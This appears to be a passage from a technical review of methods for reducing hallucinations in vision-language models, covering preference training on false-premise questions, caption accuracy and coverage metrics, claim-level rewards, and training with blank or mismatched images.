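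The choice of pairs therefore matters a lot. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) reports that plain DPO generally left replies to false-premise questions unchanged, but that after training with the paper's own method, OPA-DPO, the model could recognise false premises and give a reasoned reply. In image descriptions, OPA-DPO reduces hallucinations partly through a conservative strategy that can omit ambiguous details. Another weakness is that a rejected answer may be mostly true, so *HII-DPO* (2026) restricts the comparison to the hallucinated sentences.

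### Questions that assert something false

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) separate three reasons why a model might accept an absent object. Their benchmark, HalluScope, has four questions about each picture. For a picture of a baseball game, the first three are whether there is a bat, which is present, a statue, which is absent and out of place, and a baseball cap, which is absent but plausible. The fourth is what logo is on the batter's cap. To choose the plausible object, they add up how strongly each absent candidate is associated with the objects in the picture and take the one with the highest total.

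When asked directly whether an object was in the image, LLaVA-1.5 recognised 95% of present objects and correctly denied 59% of plausible absent ones. When the question assumed that an absent object was present, the model rejected the false premise only 6% of the time. The images and absent objects were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the wording of the question rather than from poor visual recognition.

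To correct this, Khayatan and colleagues developed HalluVL-DPO, which trains a model on preference pairs made from 27,400 computer-generated images. They gave the model true or false hints about which objects were present so that it would write both the good and the bad answers itself. The pairs cover true premises as well as false ones. A separate language model scored the contrast within each pair from 1 to 3, and that score multiplies the pair's loss. A pair in which one answer clearly says a missing object is absent and the other accepts it as present therefore counts three times as much as a pair that differs only in wording. The researchers trained on 20,000 pairs.

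The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training with the weighted loss. CP-Bench is a separate benchmark of questions with true and false premises.

| Question | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Is a present object there? | 94.9 → 84.3 | 93.3 → 92.0 |
| Is an unrelated absent object there? | 89.2 → 95.2 | 96.6 → 96.4 |
| Is a plausible absent object there? | 58.5 → 81.3 | 85.3 → 84.8 |
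| HalluScope, plausible absent object taken for granted | 5.9 → 84.7 | 58.0 → 82.8 |
| CP-Bench, false premise | 0.5 → 73.5 | 19.2 → 75.0 |
| CP-Bench, true premise | 100 → 72.4 | 88.0 → 69.6 |

A good part of LLaVA's gain comes from answering "no" more often. Its accuracy rose by 23 points on plausible absent objects but fell by 11 points on objects that were present, so the average of the two rose by only 6 points. On CP-Bench, the original model never disputed a true premise, while the trained model got more than a quarter of the questions with true premises wrong.

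However, LLaVA did not simply learn to reject every premise. Its average on the true and false questions of CP-Bench rose from 50% to 73%, and a model that always accepts or always rejects the premise would average 50%. LLaVA may now extract more information from the image, or it may make better use of what it already extracted. A model that detected that a cap was missing but almost always accepted the question's premise anyway would improve just by doing so less often.

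Qwen2-VL's results favour the second explanation. Its accuracy on all three direct questions stayed within about a point of its starting level, while its rejection of false premises on HalluScope rose by 25 points, so it got better at challenging questions but not at recognising objects. A comparison on LLaVA also favours this explanation. When Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA on their version of an earlier preference dataset, Antidote, it rejected 82% of the false premises on HalluScope, but its accuracy on direct questions about the same absent objects fell from 58.5% to 53.9%.

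The benefits also tended to be limited to questions like those in training. When the team removed one type of pair, performance fell mainly on benchmarks with similar questions. The exception was pairs with wrong details about real objects, whose removal hurt performance on every benchmark. HalluScope and CP-Bench contain only real images and claims that the image can confirm or refute, so they do not test whether the model would decline to answer a question that the image leaves open.

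### Finely detailed false claims

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *FINER* that a model that rejects obvious falsehoods may still miss subtle ones. They asked InternVL3.5-14B, an open model, yes/no questions whose right answer was always "no". The model was right about 80% of the time when the question named the wrong animal, but about 20% of the time when the question described a cat and the chair it sat on at length and got only the chair's appearance wrong.

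A model could get a perfect score on that test by always answering "no", so their main benchmarks pair each false question with a true one. Suppose the picture shows a cat and a door frame. The false question is "Can you see cat and pillar?" The options are "Yes" and four answers that begin "No, but I can see" and name different combinations of objects. Only the one naming "cat and door frame" is right. The true question is about the cat and the door frame, and the right answer is "Yes". The model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly. Random guessing succeeds on 4% of pairs, or 6.25% if the guesser first picks "yes" or "no" with equal chance.

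Other sets of questions change one of several attributes or relations. The hardest set contains "what" questions with a false detail, such as what is looking out of a light grey door when the door is dark green. The right option corrects the colour, and the others each name an animal.

Models trained with earlier methods do badly on FINER-CompreCap, the benchmark built on human-annotated scenes. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on a later version of LRV-Instruction scored between 4.0% and 6.8% on its four sets, no better than guessing. OPA-DPO scored between 2.2% and 10.9%. Both use older base models, and Xiao and colleagues caution that the methods differ in models and data.

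To make the training data, the researchers used a language model to extract phrases from long image captions and change one detail in each. A caption that mentions a car with a chrome bumper yields one question about the chrome bumper and another about a yellow bumper, which the car doesn't have. Each question comes with an accepted and a rejected answer. The researchers used between 40,000 and 160,000 of these examples per model, and avoided COCO images and the language models that had helped write the benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of FINER-CompreCap pairs that each model got right before and after this training.

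| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 25.3 → 48.4 | 13.0 → 38.4 | 7.6 → 24.2 | 15.3 → 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.2 → 71.4 | 62.5 → 67.0 | 30.1 → 38.3 | 28.9 → 34.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.0 → 77.1 | 72.5 → 78.9 | 49.8 → 64.1 | 23.5 → 34.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 74.5 → 80.0 | 68.1 → 78.9 | 47.0 → 71.2 | 21.8 → 30.1 |

The headline gain of 24.2 points came from InternVL3.5-14B on relations, though LLaVA-1.6 gained slightly more on attributes. On FINER-DOCCI, a larger benchmark built from written descriptions, gains ranged from 1.1 to 17.1 points. People who answered a small sample of questions from both benchmarks got at least 90% of the pairs right.

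Paired scoring rules out a simple bias towards "no", but a model could still get some pairs right by choosing the phrase that sounds most natural. This is because the correct option for both questions in a pair contains the original phrase, while a language model wrote the alternatives. Training on phrases altered in much the same way could make a model better at picking the natural one, so results on other teams' benchmarks are better evidence.

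Xiao and colleagues tested four models on eight benchmarks. All four improved on six of them, and LLaVA-1.6 got slightly worse on the other two, DASH and CRPE. The largest gains, between 6.0 and 19.3 points, were on HaloQuest, where models answer in their own words. On MMHal-Bench, which also uses free-form answers, hallucination rates fell by 1 to 5 points. Gains were 1.7 to 3.3 points on HallusionBench, 0.6 to 0.8 on POPE, and 0.4 to 1.8 on RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels. On AMBER, which asks about objects, attributes and relations, LLaVA-1.6 gained 6.9 points and the others 0.4 to 1.4. On DASH, whose images are chosen to provoke false "yes" answers, the two InternVL models gained 6.2 and 5.5 points and Qwen2.5-VL gained 2.0, while LLaVA-1.6 lost 0.6. LLaVA-1.6 also lost 0.5 points on CRPE, a test of relations, where the others gained up to 1.8.

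### Better sight or a readier "no"

Xiao and colleagues checked for excessive rejection with six general benchmarks, and each model's average score rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points. This suggests that the models kept their general ability, but tests of reading charts or finding small objects give a model few chances to reject a true premise.

On POPE's separate sets, both InternVL models improved on adversarial questions after training but lost about half a point on random ones. Answering "no" more often would produce this pattern, because the models would miss some correct "yes" answers and gain little on the random set, where the absent objects are easy to rule out. But the supplement to *FINER* also gives results for RePOPE, which corrects POPE's labels, and there both models improved on all three sets, including the random one.

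Xiao and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-8B on false questions only, using two methods. Ordinary instruction tuning on the accepted answers lowered its RePOPE accuracy from 91.5% to 69.1%, while DPO raised it to 93.1%. This suggests that DPO's preference pairs prevent blanket denial, but some of the drop may have come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and was twenty times as high in the instruction-tuning run.

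Researchers can also measure directly how much an answer depends on the picture. Zhou and colleagues calculate the difference between the log-probability of the correct answer given the real image and given random noise instead. This difference grew by 9% when they trained a model to generate the question as well as the answer from the picture, without adding any negative instructions. Taking the same measurement before and after training on false questions would help show whether answers had come to depend more on the picture.

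The clearest control in *FINER* is its breakdown of HaloQuest by question type. Some questions have a false premise, some ask for information the picture does not provide, such as the dogs' names, and others are visually challenging but answerable. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Model | Visually challenging | Insufficient context | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.5 → 50.5 | 38.0 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 73.9 |
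| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.5 → 65.9 | 76.0 → 86.7 | 79.2 → 87.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 66.5 → 65.9 | 51.2 → 66.9 | 64.4 → 80.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 63.7 → 63.7 | 54.5 → 61.2 | 70.0 → 79.2 |

The training seems to have made the models better at recognising faulty questions without much changing how well they perceive images. Scores on the visually challenging questions should have risen if the models had learned to look more carefully, but none did. The largest drop was 0.6 points, too small to suggest that the models had begun to reject questions indiscriminately.

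Every accepted answer in the training data asserts something about the picture, and the templates contain no reply like "I cannot tell". All four models still improved on questions with insufficient context, where the picture could not settle the answer. This suggests that learning to correct false claims generalises somewhat to withholding unsupported answers, at least when the question is about a real photograph that the model has been given.

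## Training captions to say only what the image shows

When a model is asked to describe a photograph, with no false premise to correct or specific question to answer, it chooses what to mention. Restraint then means leaving out what it cannot see. But a model can also avoid false statements by mentioning very little, so a low count of them can mislead in the same way as a high refusal rate.

### Counting what a caption invents and omits

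The usual count of invented objects is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has an object-level and a caption-level version:

object-level CHAIR = absent objects named / all objects named

caption-level CHAIR = captions that name an absent object / all captions

The count covers only COCO's 80 object categories. A list of synonyms maps words like "player" to "person", and a rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if either COCO's labels or the human-written captions include it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of these sources inflated the hallucination rates, partly because people often don't mention everything in a scene.

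Suppose a photograph of a park shows a person, a dog, a bench, a bicycle, an umbrella and a backpack, and a caption names the first four and a frisbee. One of the caption's five objects is absent from the photograph, so its object-level CHAIR score is 1/5 = 0.2. Removing only the frisbee lowers the score to 0, and the caption still names four of the six objects present. Removing the bicycle as well also gives a score of 0, but the caption then names only three. Because CHAIR alone cannot distinguish these two edits, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) pairs it with recall, the share of the objects present that the caption names.

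*CCCaption* (2026) extends the same pair of measures from objects to facts of any kind. Correctness is the share of the caption's facts that the image supports (precision), and completeness is the share of the image's facts that the caption includes (recall). How to weigh them depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired people preferred correct captions and others preferred captions that covered more.

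The paper's results show that a badly chosen reward can encourage models to invent objects. Developers at the time often used reinforcement learning to maximise CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions. For one model, TopDown, this training raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions mentioning an object that was not in the image from 8.4% to 13.6%. Of the four other models trained with and without reinforcement learning, two also invented more, one did not change and one improved slightly.

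### Captions that are wrong

*HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) audited all 158,000 examples that text-only GPT-4 had written for LLaVA. It found that 28.1% of sentences mentioned an object that was not in the picture, 36.0% gave a wrong relation between objects, and 33.7% gave a wrong attribute, such as a colour or size. These figures are rough because an object detector and an image-text matching model did the checking, and both make mistakes.

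To correct the data, Yu and colleagues extracted each object, relation and attribute from a description and had ChatGPT write a question about each one. Three vision-language models then answered the questions from the picture. If their answers agreed too little with the description, ChatGPT removed the doubtful detail. The three rates fell to 8.3%, 20.7% and 17.1%, while the descriptions became only 9% shorter. This process would not have removed a mistake that all three models shared.

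The researchers also made a version with extra pictures of objects pasted into scenes where they seldom appear, to weaken associations such as the one between roads and cars. They trained two models on each version and on LRV-Instruction, the earlier set of positive and negative instructions. The table shows the percentage of sentences in the models' own captions that named an object absent from the image.

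| Training data | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data | 35.0 | 32.6 |
| LRV-Instruction | 24.9 | 30.8 |
| Corrected LLaVA data | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| Corrected data and unusual scenes | 16.6 | 19.3 |

Correcting false captions therefore improved caption accuracy more than training on questions about absent objects did. Yu and colleagues did not report object recall, but they prompted for captions of similar length, and GPT-4's combined grade for detail and accuracy was highest for their data. MiniGPT-4's total score on the general benchmark MME also rose from 1,149 with the original data to 1,207 with the corrected data, so the correction doesn't seem to have reduced its general ability.

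### Captions that are too detailed

A true caption can still be a bad training target if it describes things the model can't make out. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argue that LLaVA's detailed descriptions often go beyond what the model can perceive, particularly for small or easily confused objects. A model trained to match the length and detail of these descriptions learns to keep writing after it has described everything it can perceive.

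This happens through the end-of-text token, which a language model produces to finish its reply. Suppose that after four sentences of a caption, the model gives this token a probability of 60%, but the target has a fifth sentence starting with "In", which the model gives a probability of 10%. Ordinary training makes "In" more probable at the expense of every other token, including the end-of-text token. This makes the model less likely to stop there, even if it had nothing more to report.

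Yue and colleagues changed the loss to exclude the end-of-text token wherever the target continues. If the model gives "In" a probability of 0.10 and the end-of-text token 0.60, the loss uses 0.10/(1 − 0.60) = 0.25 for "In", and raising that value no longer lowers the probability of the end-of-text token. Where the target ends, the loss is unchanged, so the model still learns to stop.

The change helps only if the model tends to stop for good reasons. To check this, the researchers altered the input and measured the probability of the end-of-text token at the end of each sentence in existing captions. Adding noise to the picture made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to stop, while adding a second picture or hiding some of the text written so far made it less likely. The number of words stayed the same, so length alone does not explain these changes. The model appears to compare the text with the picture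 and to favour stopping once it has described what it can make out.

This result gives some support to the idea that image-anchored training teaches a habit of consulting the evidence. The model was more inclined to stop writing when the picture was noisy, even though LLaVA's data has no examples that teach this. Still, that tendency falls well short of reporting that the picture is unreadable.

Yue and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for one pass over LLaVA's instruction data with the modified loss, and tested it on 500 COCO images. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, and the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 15.4% to 11.3%. The average caption shrank from 101 words to 76, while recall fell only from 77.1% to 74.3%. More training with the ordinary loss did not produce a similar improvement.

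Any method that shortens captions will remove some mistakes, so the researchers also tried cutting captions off partway and penalising length. Both removed fewer hallucinations or lost more recall than relying on the model's own stopping point, which therefore contains some information about what the model can see. Relying on it did not reduce recall for MiniGPT-v2, but recall fell from 64.8% to 57.1% for the original LLaVA.

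Removing the fifth of the training examples that most discouraged stopping had a similar effect. LLaVA trained on the rest named an absent object in 27.0% of its captions, compared with 35.4% when trained on the full data, though its recall fell by about six points. Removing the fifth that least discouraged stopping instead raised the rate to 46.6% and made the captions much longer. The average length of the training examples barely changed in either case, so the difference came from whether the targets continued at points where the model would have stopped.

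Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence when they fine-tuned a text-only language model on a mixture of facts it had already learned and facts that were new to it. As the model learned the new facts, it made more mistakes about things it had learned before fine-tuning. The training answers were correct, but the model had no basis for some of them, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments on guessing.

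Even today's much stronger models can become less accurate when trained to imitate detailed captions. Gao, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B on 78,144 video captions from Gemini 3.0 Pro (*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). On VCapsBench, which tests captions with questions about each video, coverage rose from 71.5% to 77.5%, but inconsistency with the video also rose, from 14.3% to 16.8%. On DREAM-1K, which compares the events in a caption with those in a reference description, precision fell from 33.4% to 31.4%, while recall rose by less than half a point. Gao and colleagues note that imitation tends to pass on the teacher's style and confidence rather than its grounding in fact.

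### From corrected captions to rewards for single claims

Unlike a better set of captions, RLHF-V, a method from 2023, showed a model which of its own statements were false. People rewrote the false parts of the model's descriptions, and a form of DPO then trained the model with the corrected description as the accepted answer and the original as the rejected one. RLAIF-V, from 2024, replaced the people with open models, which split each description into claims and judged whether each was true.

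More recent work often uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on claims. The model writes several captions for the same picture. A language model splits each caption into small claims, such as "the dog is brown", and a vision-language model checks them against the picture. Precision is the share of the caption's claims that pass this check. Recall is the share of claims in a reference caption, usually written by a stronger model, that the caption covers. Training then makes captions that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

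FeedQuill, a method from 2025, trained two separate reward models, one for correctness and one for completeness. Its developers tested it on their own benchmark, DeCapBench, using a score called DCScore that combines the two. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) reports that FeedQuill raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's DCScore from 23.0 to 34.5.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) shows why a single score for the whole caption is a risky reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-32B to imitate Gemini's captions of two million images, then used reinforcement learning on 10,000 of the images with several rewards. In one version, Gemini 3 Pro scored each caption out of ten. Its instructions mentioned coverage but set a heavier penalty for hallucination than for omission. Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts.

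The researchers' alternative has Gemini list the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, check each one against the image and grade the errors by severity. The simpler of their two rewards is

R = 1 − E/(w_max × D)

where D is the number of differences, E is the sum of the weights of the caption's errors and w_max is the largest weight. The default weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6 for minor, medium and major errors. If there are four differences and the caption has one minor and one major error, E is 2.6 and the reward is 1 − 2.6/(1.6 × 4) = 0.59. An omitted detail counts as an error too, so saying nothing about it has a cost.

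The second reward also compares the caption's errors with those in the reference. The researchers varied its weights and counted errors on 160 human-captioned images. With equal weights, the average caption had 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. The default weights gave 1.60 and 0.76, and a stronger penalty for severe errors gave 1.32 and 0.92. Going from the first setting to the last removed two hallucinations for every extra missing fact, a trade-off many users would accept.

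Gemini wrote the captions for the first round of training and the references for the second, judged the captions during training, and counted the errors in the final test. Human experts reviewed about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87% of them. When GPT-5.2 counted errors in the same captions, its counts correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for hallucinations but only 0.33 for missing facts. The coverage figures are therefore less certain than the hallucination figures.

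Gao and colleagues separated the effects of precision and recall more directly. Their reward gives full credit to a claim that the video supports and the reference includes, half credit to a supported claim that the reference omits, and none to an unsupported claim. If the video supports eight of a caption's ten claims and the reference includes five of those eight, the precision score is (5 + 0.5 × 3)/10 = 0.65. The half credit lets the model add true details without giving it an incentive to pad the caption with trivial ones. The total reward weights precision at 70% and recall at 30%, with a further penalty for excessive length.

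After the imitation stage, they trained on 8,000 videos with different versions of the reward. The table shows the results on DREAM-1K, in percent.

| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 31.4 | 38.8 |
| One score for the whole caption | 36.5 | 38.4 |
| Precision reward only | 43.1 | 34.6 |
| Recall reward only | 36.4 | 39.9 |
| Both rewards | 48.2 | 36.3 |

Rewarding precision alone reduced recall by about four points. Rewarding recall alone improved precision, perhaps because only supported claims can count towards recall. Combining the two rewards gave by far the highest precision, though recall remained 2.5 points below the imitation-only model's. On VCapsBench, the combined reward lowered the inconsistency rate from 16.8% to 13.8% and raised coverage from 77.5% to 78.6%. So a model can become much more accurate with little or no loss of coverage, but only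 if the reward includes both precision and recall.

### Better sight, shorter text or a better choice of claims

Captions could become more accurate because a model sees more, writes less or chooses better what to write. The best evidence on length comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained three models on about 90,000 images with rewards for precision, recall and good writing. They withheld the writing reward if a caption was less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. Writing less cannot explain the gains in two of the models, because their captions became longer. LLaVA-1.5-7B's DCScore rose from 23.0 to 36.6 with captions about two thirds longer, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 46.0 to 53.4 with captions about 40% longer.

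Without a length rule, however, the model can learn to say too little. When the rule was removed, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's captions became 38% shorter than before training and its DCScore fell from 43.3 to 39.0. A maximum length alone didn't help. With both a minimum and a maximum, the score was 52.0, and it was still 51.8 without the recall reward, which encourages coverage. The minimum length, rather than the recall reward, seems to be mainly what kept the model from saying too little. Removing the precision reward instead lowered the score to 41.2, so the gain also depended on checking claims against the picture.

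There is less evidence that training improved the models' perception. *ClaimDiff-RL* kept the image encoder frozen, so the model could only learn to make better use of the vectors it already received from the encoder. When *ClaimDiff-RL* applied the simpler reward to Qwen3-VL-32B without the imitation stage, the model's average on five visual question benchmarks rose from 66.9 to 67.5. After Ye and colleagues' training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average on ten general benchmarks rose from 72.6 to 72.7. If perception had improved much, these scores should have risen by more.

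The biggest change may have been in the kind of claim the models made. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a cartoon shows SpongeBob near a sack with impact lines around it. The original Qwen3-VL-30B mistook the lines for water and wrote that SpongeBob was being drenched. The trained model described the sack on the floor, the streaks around it and a character reaching towards it. Both models recognised the scene, but the trained one reported what was visible and left out the supposed cause.

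Checking claims is not enough to produce this change if the model can make claims that are hard to refute. One version of Ye and colleagues' model described a photograph of three stone blocks as serene, harmonious and "a testament to the power of appreciation for the natural world". They prevented most of this by giving credit only for things that a person could point to in the picture. The resulting caption described the blocks' cracks, grooves and rounded tops, although it still ended on their "historical significance". Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can undervalue reasonable inferences.

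The modified end-of-text loss teaches the model when to stop, and it makes captions shorter. Claim-level rewards can make captions both longer and more accurate, so they must also change what the model writes before it stops. The most plausible explanation is that the model learns which kinds of statement tend to match the picture. This lesson is broader than correcting errors about particular objects, and it resembles a general habit of consulting the evidence, at least when there is a real picture to describe.

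### Uncertainty and unanswerable questions

Some caption rewards discourage a model from admitting uncertainty. Otherwise, a model could avoid errors by adding "possibly" to every doubtful claim. *ClaimDiff-RL* therefore instructs Gemini to treat vague statements as errors when the image is clear but allow them when it is ambiguous. However, a further penalty applies to phrases such as "appears", "perhaps" and "hard to tell" regardless of what the image shows. The model may use one such phrase for every 90 words, and each extra one reduces the reward by about 10%. A 180-word caption with five of them has three too many and keeps 74% of its reward.

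Penalizing hedging phrases lowered their rate from 1.75 to 0.89 per hundred words, while hallucinations fell only from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption. The penalty makes sense for a captioner that hedges about things it can see. But it applies equally to an honest statement that a distant sign is hard to read, so it could teach the model to omit the sign or guess what is on it.

A claim-level reward could teach a model to respond correctly to a blank picture. A competent judge shown a black rectangle would reject any claim about a brown dog and accept the claim that the image is blank. But these studies used ordinary images and videos, so their models had little or no chance to learn this.

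The published scores are also weak evidence of how models handle questions that a picture cannot answer. Yue and colleagues tested only captions, and they list visual question answering among the tasks they did not cover. The general benchmarks in *ClaimDiff-RL* and *BalCapRL* mainly measure how often a model gives the right answer. Gao and colleagues' model scored 95.8% on a test of whether misleading prompts distort its descriptions, compared with 87.4% for the original Qwen3-VL-30B. This is encouraging, but resisting a misleading prompt is closer to rejecting a false premise than to recognising that a real picture does not answer a question.

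Zhou and colleagues came nearer to testing how models handle unanswerable questions, though they did not train on captions alone. Training on questions as well as answers lowered caption-level CHAIR by 2.2 points and object-level CHAIR by 1.7. On VizWiz, the overall score rose from 54.4 to 55.6 for LLaVA-1.5-7B but fell from 56.5 to 56.0 for the 13B version. Because this score combines answerable and unanswerable questions, it does not show whether either model declined more of the unanswerable ones. Scoring the two groups separately, before and after caption training, would test whether a model that leaves unseen details out of its descriptions also declines to give them when a user asks.

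## Training with blank and mismatched images

The training described so far used only real pictures that fit the request. Ahmed and colleagues added blank and mismatched images and trained the model to decline to answer questions about them. They also trained the same model on valid images alone, which comes close to the cleanest test of the two hypotheses. That model became more accurate on real pictures, but it answered almost every question about blank or mismatched images.

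### One question, four images

The material comes from ten existing question sets and includes chest radiographs, pathology slides, scanned documents, scene text and video frames. Each question is grouped with its own image and three counterfactual images (one black, one from the same domain and one from another domain). Ahmed and colleagues used 3,000 of these groups for training, 500 for development and 1,000 for the final test.

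To keep test material out of training, the researchers put questions that shared an image or exact wording in the same set, and drew each mismatched image from the same set as its question. Earlier stages of the project had already used 712 of the 1,000 test groups, but mirage rates also fell sharply on the other 288.

When the image is valid, the target is the dataset's answer, usually a word or two. For a black image, the target is a statement that the image is blank, and for a wrong image, a statement that it does not show what the question asks about. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the language model. The full method, TIDE, first adjusts the connector by contrasting right and wrong images, but the comparisons in the next table leave out that stage.

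The main judge was GPT-5.5, which does not count an accurate description of a wrong image as a mirage. Two people labelled 420 replies without seeing its verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge's agreement with these labels had a kappa of 0.628, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It flagged 96% of the replies that people called mirages, but people agreed with only 60% of its mirage verdicts, so the published rates are probably too high. The main result still holds with the human labels, by which the full method lowered one model's mirage rate from 0.394 to 0.118, compared with 0.448 to 0.139 by the judge's verdicts.

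### What each kind of example adds

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 500 development groups after separate training runs. The mirage rate pools the three kinds of invalid input, and the next three columns give the rate for each kind. False abstention and accuracy are measured on questions paired with their own images.

| Training examples | Mirage rate | Blank | Same-domain wrong image | Other-domain wrong image | False abstention | Accuracy |
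|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.447 | 0.724 | 0.372 | 0.246 | 0.016 | 0.490 |
| Valid images only | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.000 | 0.562 |
| LRV-Instruction | 0.739 | 0.822 | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.014 | 0.540 |
| Valid, plus unanswerable questions about valid images | 0.773 | 0.912 | 0.720 | 0.688 | 0.004 | 0.568 |
| Valid and blank | 0.611 | 0.000 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.000 | 0.590 |
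| Valid and same-domain wrong | 0.309 | 0.624 | 0.254 | 0.050 | 0.108 | 0.538 |
| Valid and other-domain wrong | 0.411 | 0.678 | 0.478 | 0.078 | 0.028 | 0.582 |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong | 0.128 | 0.218 | 0.150 | 0.016 | 0.264 | 0.472 |
| All four | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.170 | 0.014 | 0.222 | 0.518 |

The examples in the second row are image-anchored instructions in the strict sense. After the model was trained on them, its mirage rate more than doubled, while its accuracy on valid images rose by 7 points. If the training had taught a general habit of consulting the evidence, the mirage rate should have fallen.

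LRV-Instruction adds answers that deny something about a real picture, and these made up half of the 12,000 examples in this run. The mirage rate still rose well above the original model's, so learning to make such denials evidently did not teach this model to say that a black rectangle doesn't show the object it is asked about. The rate was lower than after training on valid images only. The denials may have helped a little, but the two datasets also differ in their pictures and in the length of their answers. Both results come from a single training run on one model.

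Training on blank images barely generalised. The model declined to answer on every black image but still produced mirages on 92% of wrong images. Training on wrong images generalised further. Training on wrong images from the same domain nearly eliminated mirages on those from other domains, while the reverse transfer was weaker. Training on both kinds of wrong image cut the mirage rate on blank images to 21.8%, though the model had seen no blank images in training.

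Carefully choosing the mismatched images made little difference. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced them with randomly chosen training images, the mirage rate was 0.058, and with one shared wording for every decline it was 0.055. In two further training runs, random images did about 0.02 worse than the chosen ones.

Adding more kinds of invalid image also raised the share of declines in the training data from half to three quarters, so some of the improvement could reflect a greater tendency to decline. False abstention did rise. But declines also made up three quarters of the targets in the run with unanswerable questions, and that model wrongly declined only 2 of 500 valid questions while its mirage rate stayed high. The type of input paired with the declines matters more than the number of declines, as in Kang and colleagues' trivia experiments.

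Those unanswerable questions came from 36 templates, on topics such as who is in the picture, when it was taken or what lies outside the frame. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the model based its refusals on the question's wording. They note that it declined about 60% of invalid inputs in the three document and scene-text domains, where the questions resemble the templates, and at most 5% in the other domains.

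The model almost never declined the same document questions when they came with their proper images, so the image, and not only the wording, must have influenced its decisions in those domains. This may be because the answers have to be read off the page, and a wrong page doesn't contain them. If so, declining learned on valid images can transfer to wrong images when guessing is hard, which is some evidence for a general rule. The effect is much weaker than that of training on the wrong images themselves.

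### Lost restraint or shorter answers

Two effects of the training may explain the 0.964. The more obvious is that answerable questions taught the model that every question has an answer. The training also taught it to answer in a word or two, and brevity alone can produce mirages. When Ahmed and colleagues told the original model to answer directly and not explain, its mirage rate rose from 0.447 to 0.899 without any training.

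In a pilot on 100 groups, the instruction raised the rate from 0.72 to 1.00 on blank images, from 0.36 to 0.91 on wrong images from the same domain, and from 0.29 to 0.85 on wrong images from other domains. Training on valid images produced nearly the same pattern. One can therefore reasonably infer that learned brevity explains part of the rise, though these experiments do not establish it.

The original model's long replies show how this could happen. In one case, the model received a question about bright areas around the aorta in a CT scan, but the image was a photograph of a whiteboard. The model described the notes on the board and said there was no medical information, which the judge rightly did not count as a mirage. A model that has learned to reply with two words, such as "lymph nodes", can't include such a remark.

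Training on valid images raised the mirage rate from 0.741 to 1.000 under the judge that Asadi and colleagues used, which gives no credit for describing the wrong picture. That is half the rise under the main judge. Much of the increase on the main measure may therefore come from replies that no longer describe the picture, rather than from replies that no longer express doubt.

Short answers probably don't fully explain the rise in the mirage rate, because training on LRV-Instruction, whose targets include explanations of why a question is misleading, also raised it. Training on the same valid images with full-sentence answers would separate the two explanations. Under either one, the examples did not make the model more restrained.

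A model that has learned when to decline can also be asked for short answers without producing many more mirages. After training with the full method, the instruction to answer directly raised the mirage rate only from 0.139 to 0.156. The original model's rate depended heavily on the prompt. In the pilot, an instruction to rely on the visual evidence lowered it to 0.34, and the instruction to answer directly raised it to 0.92.

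### Fifteen training runs

Ahmed and colleagues applied the full method with the same settings to ten models, some with more than one random seed, for 15 runs in all. On the final test, the original models had mirage rates from 0.450 to 0.882. After training, the rates ranged from 0.029 to 0.181, and every run improved.

The improvement was smallest on wrong images from the same domain. Averaged over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate on these images fell from 0.375 to 0.244, compared with a fall from 0.739 to 0.004 on blank images and from 0.237 to 0.035 on wrong images from another domain. All 15 trained models did worst on same-domain images. Another patient's chest radiograph can look much like the right one, while a black rectangle or a beach photograph is obviously the wrong image.

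The remaining mirages seem to come as much from the model failing to see that an image is wrong as from failing to hold back an answer. With the adapter alone, the same-domain mirage rate was 0.060 for the third of wrong images least similar to the right one and 0.359 for the most similar third. Most of that difference was between domains, since radiographs resemble one another far more than street scenes do. Within a domain, similarity had little effect.

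In a preliminary study, the domains where the model most often answered questions about wrong images were largely the same ones where it most often rejected right images (rank correlation of 0.82 over ten domains). A model that could not tell right images from wrong ones would make both mistakes, whereas one that only leaned towards answering or declining would show the opposite pattern.

Results with blurred images are more encouraging. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images, the share of questions that the adapter-trained model declined rose from 22% to 75%. Blurred images were not among the invalid inputs in training. The model therefore declines more often when images lose evidence, or at least when they look unusual, and not just when it sees the kinds of invalid input it was trained on.

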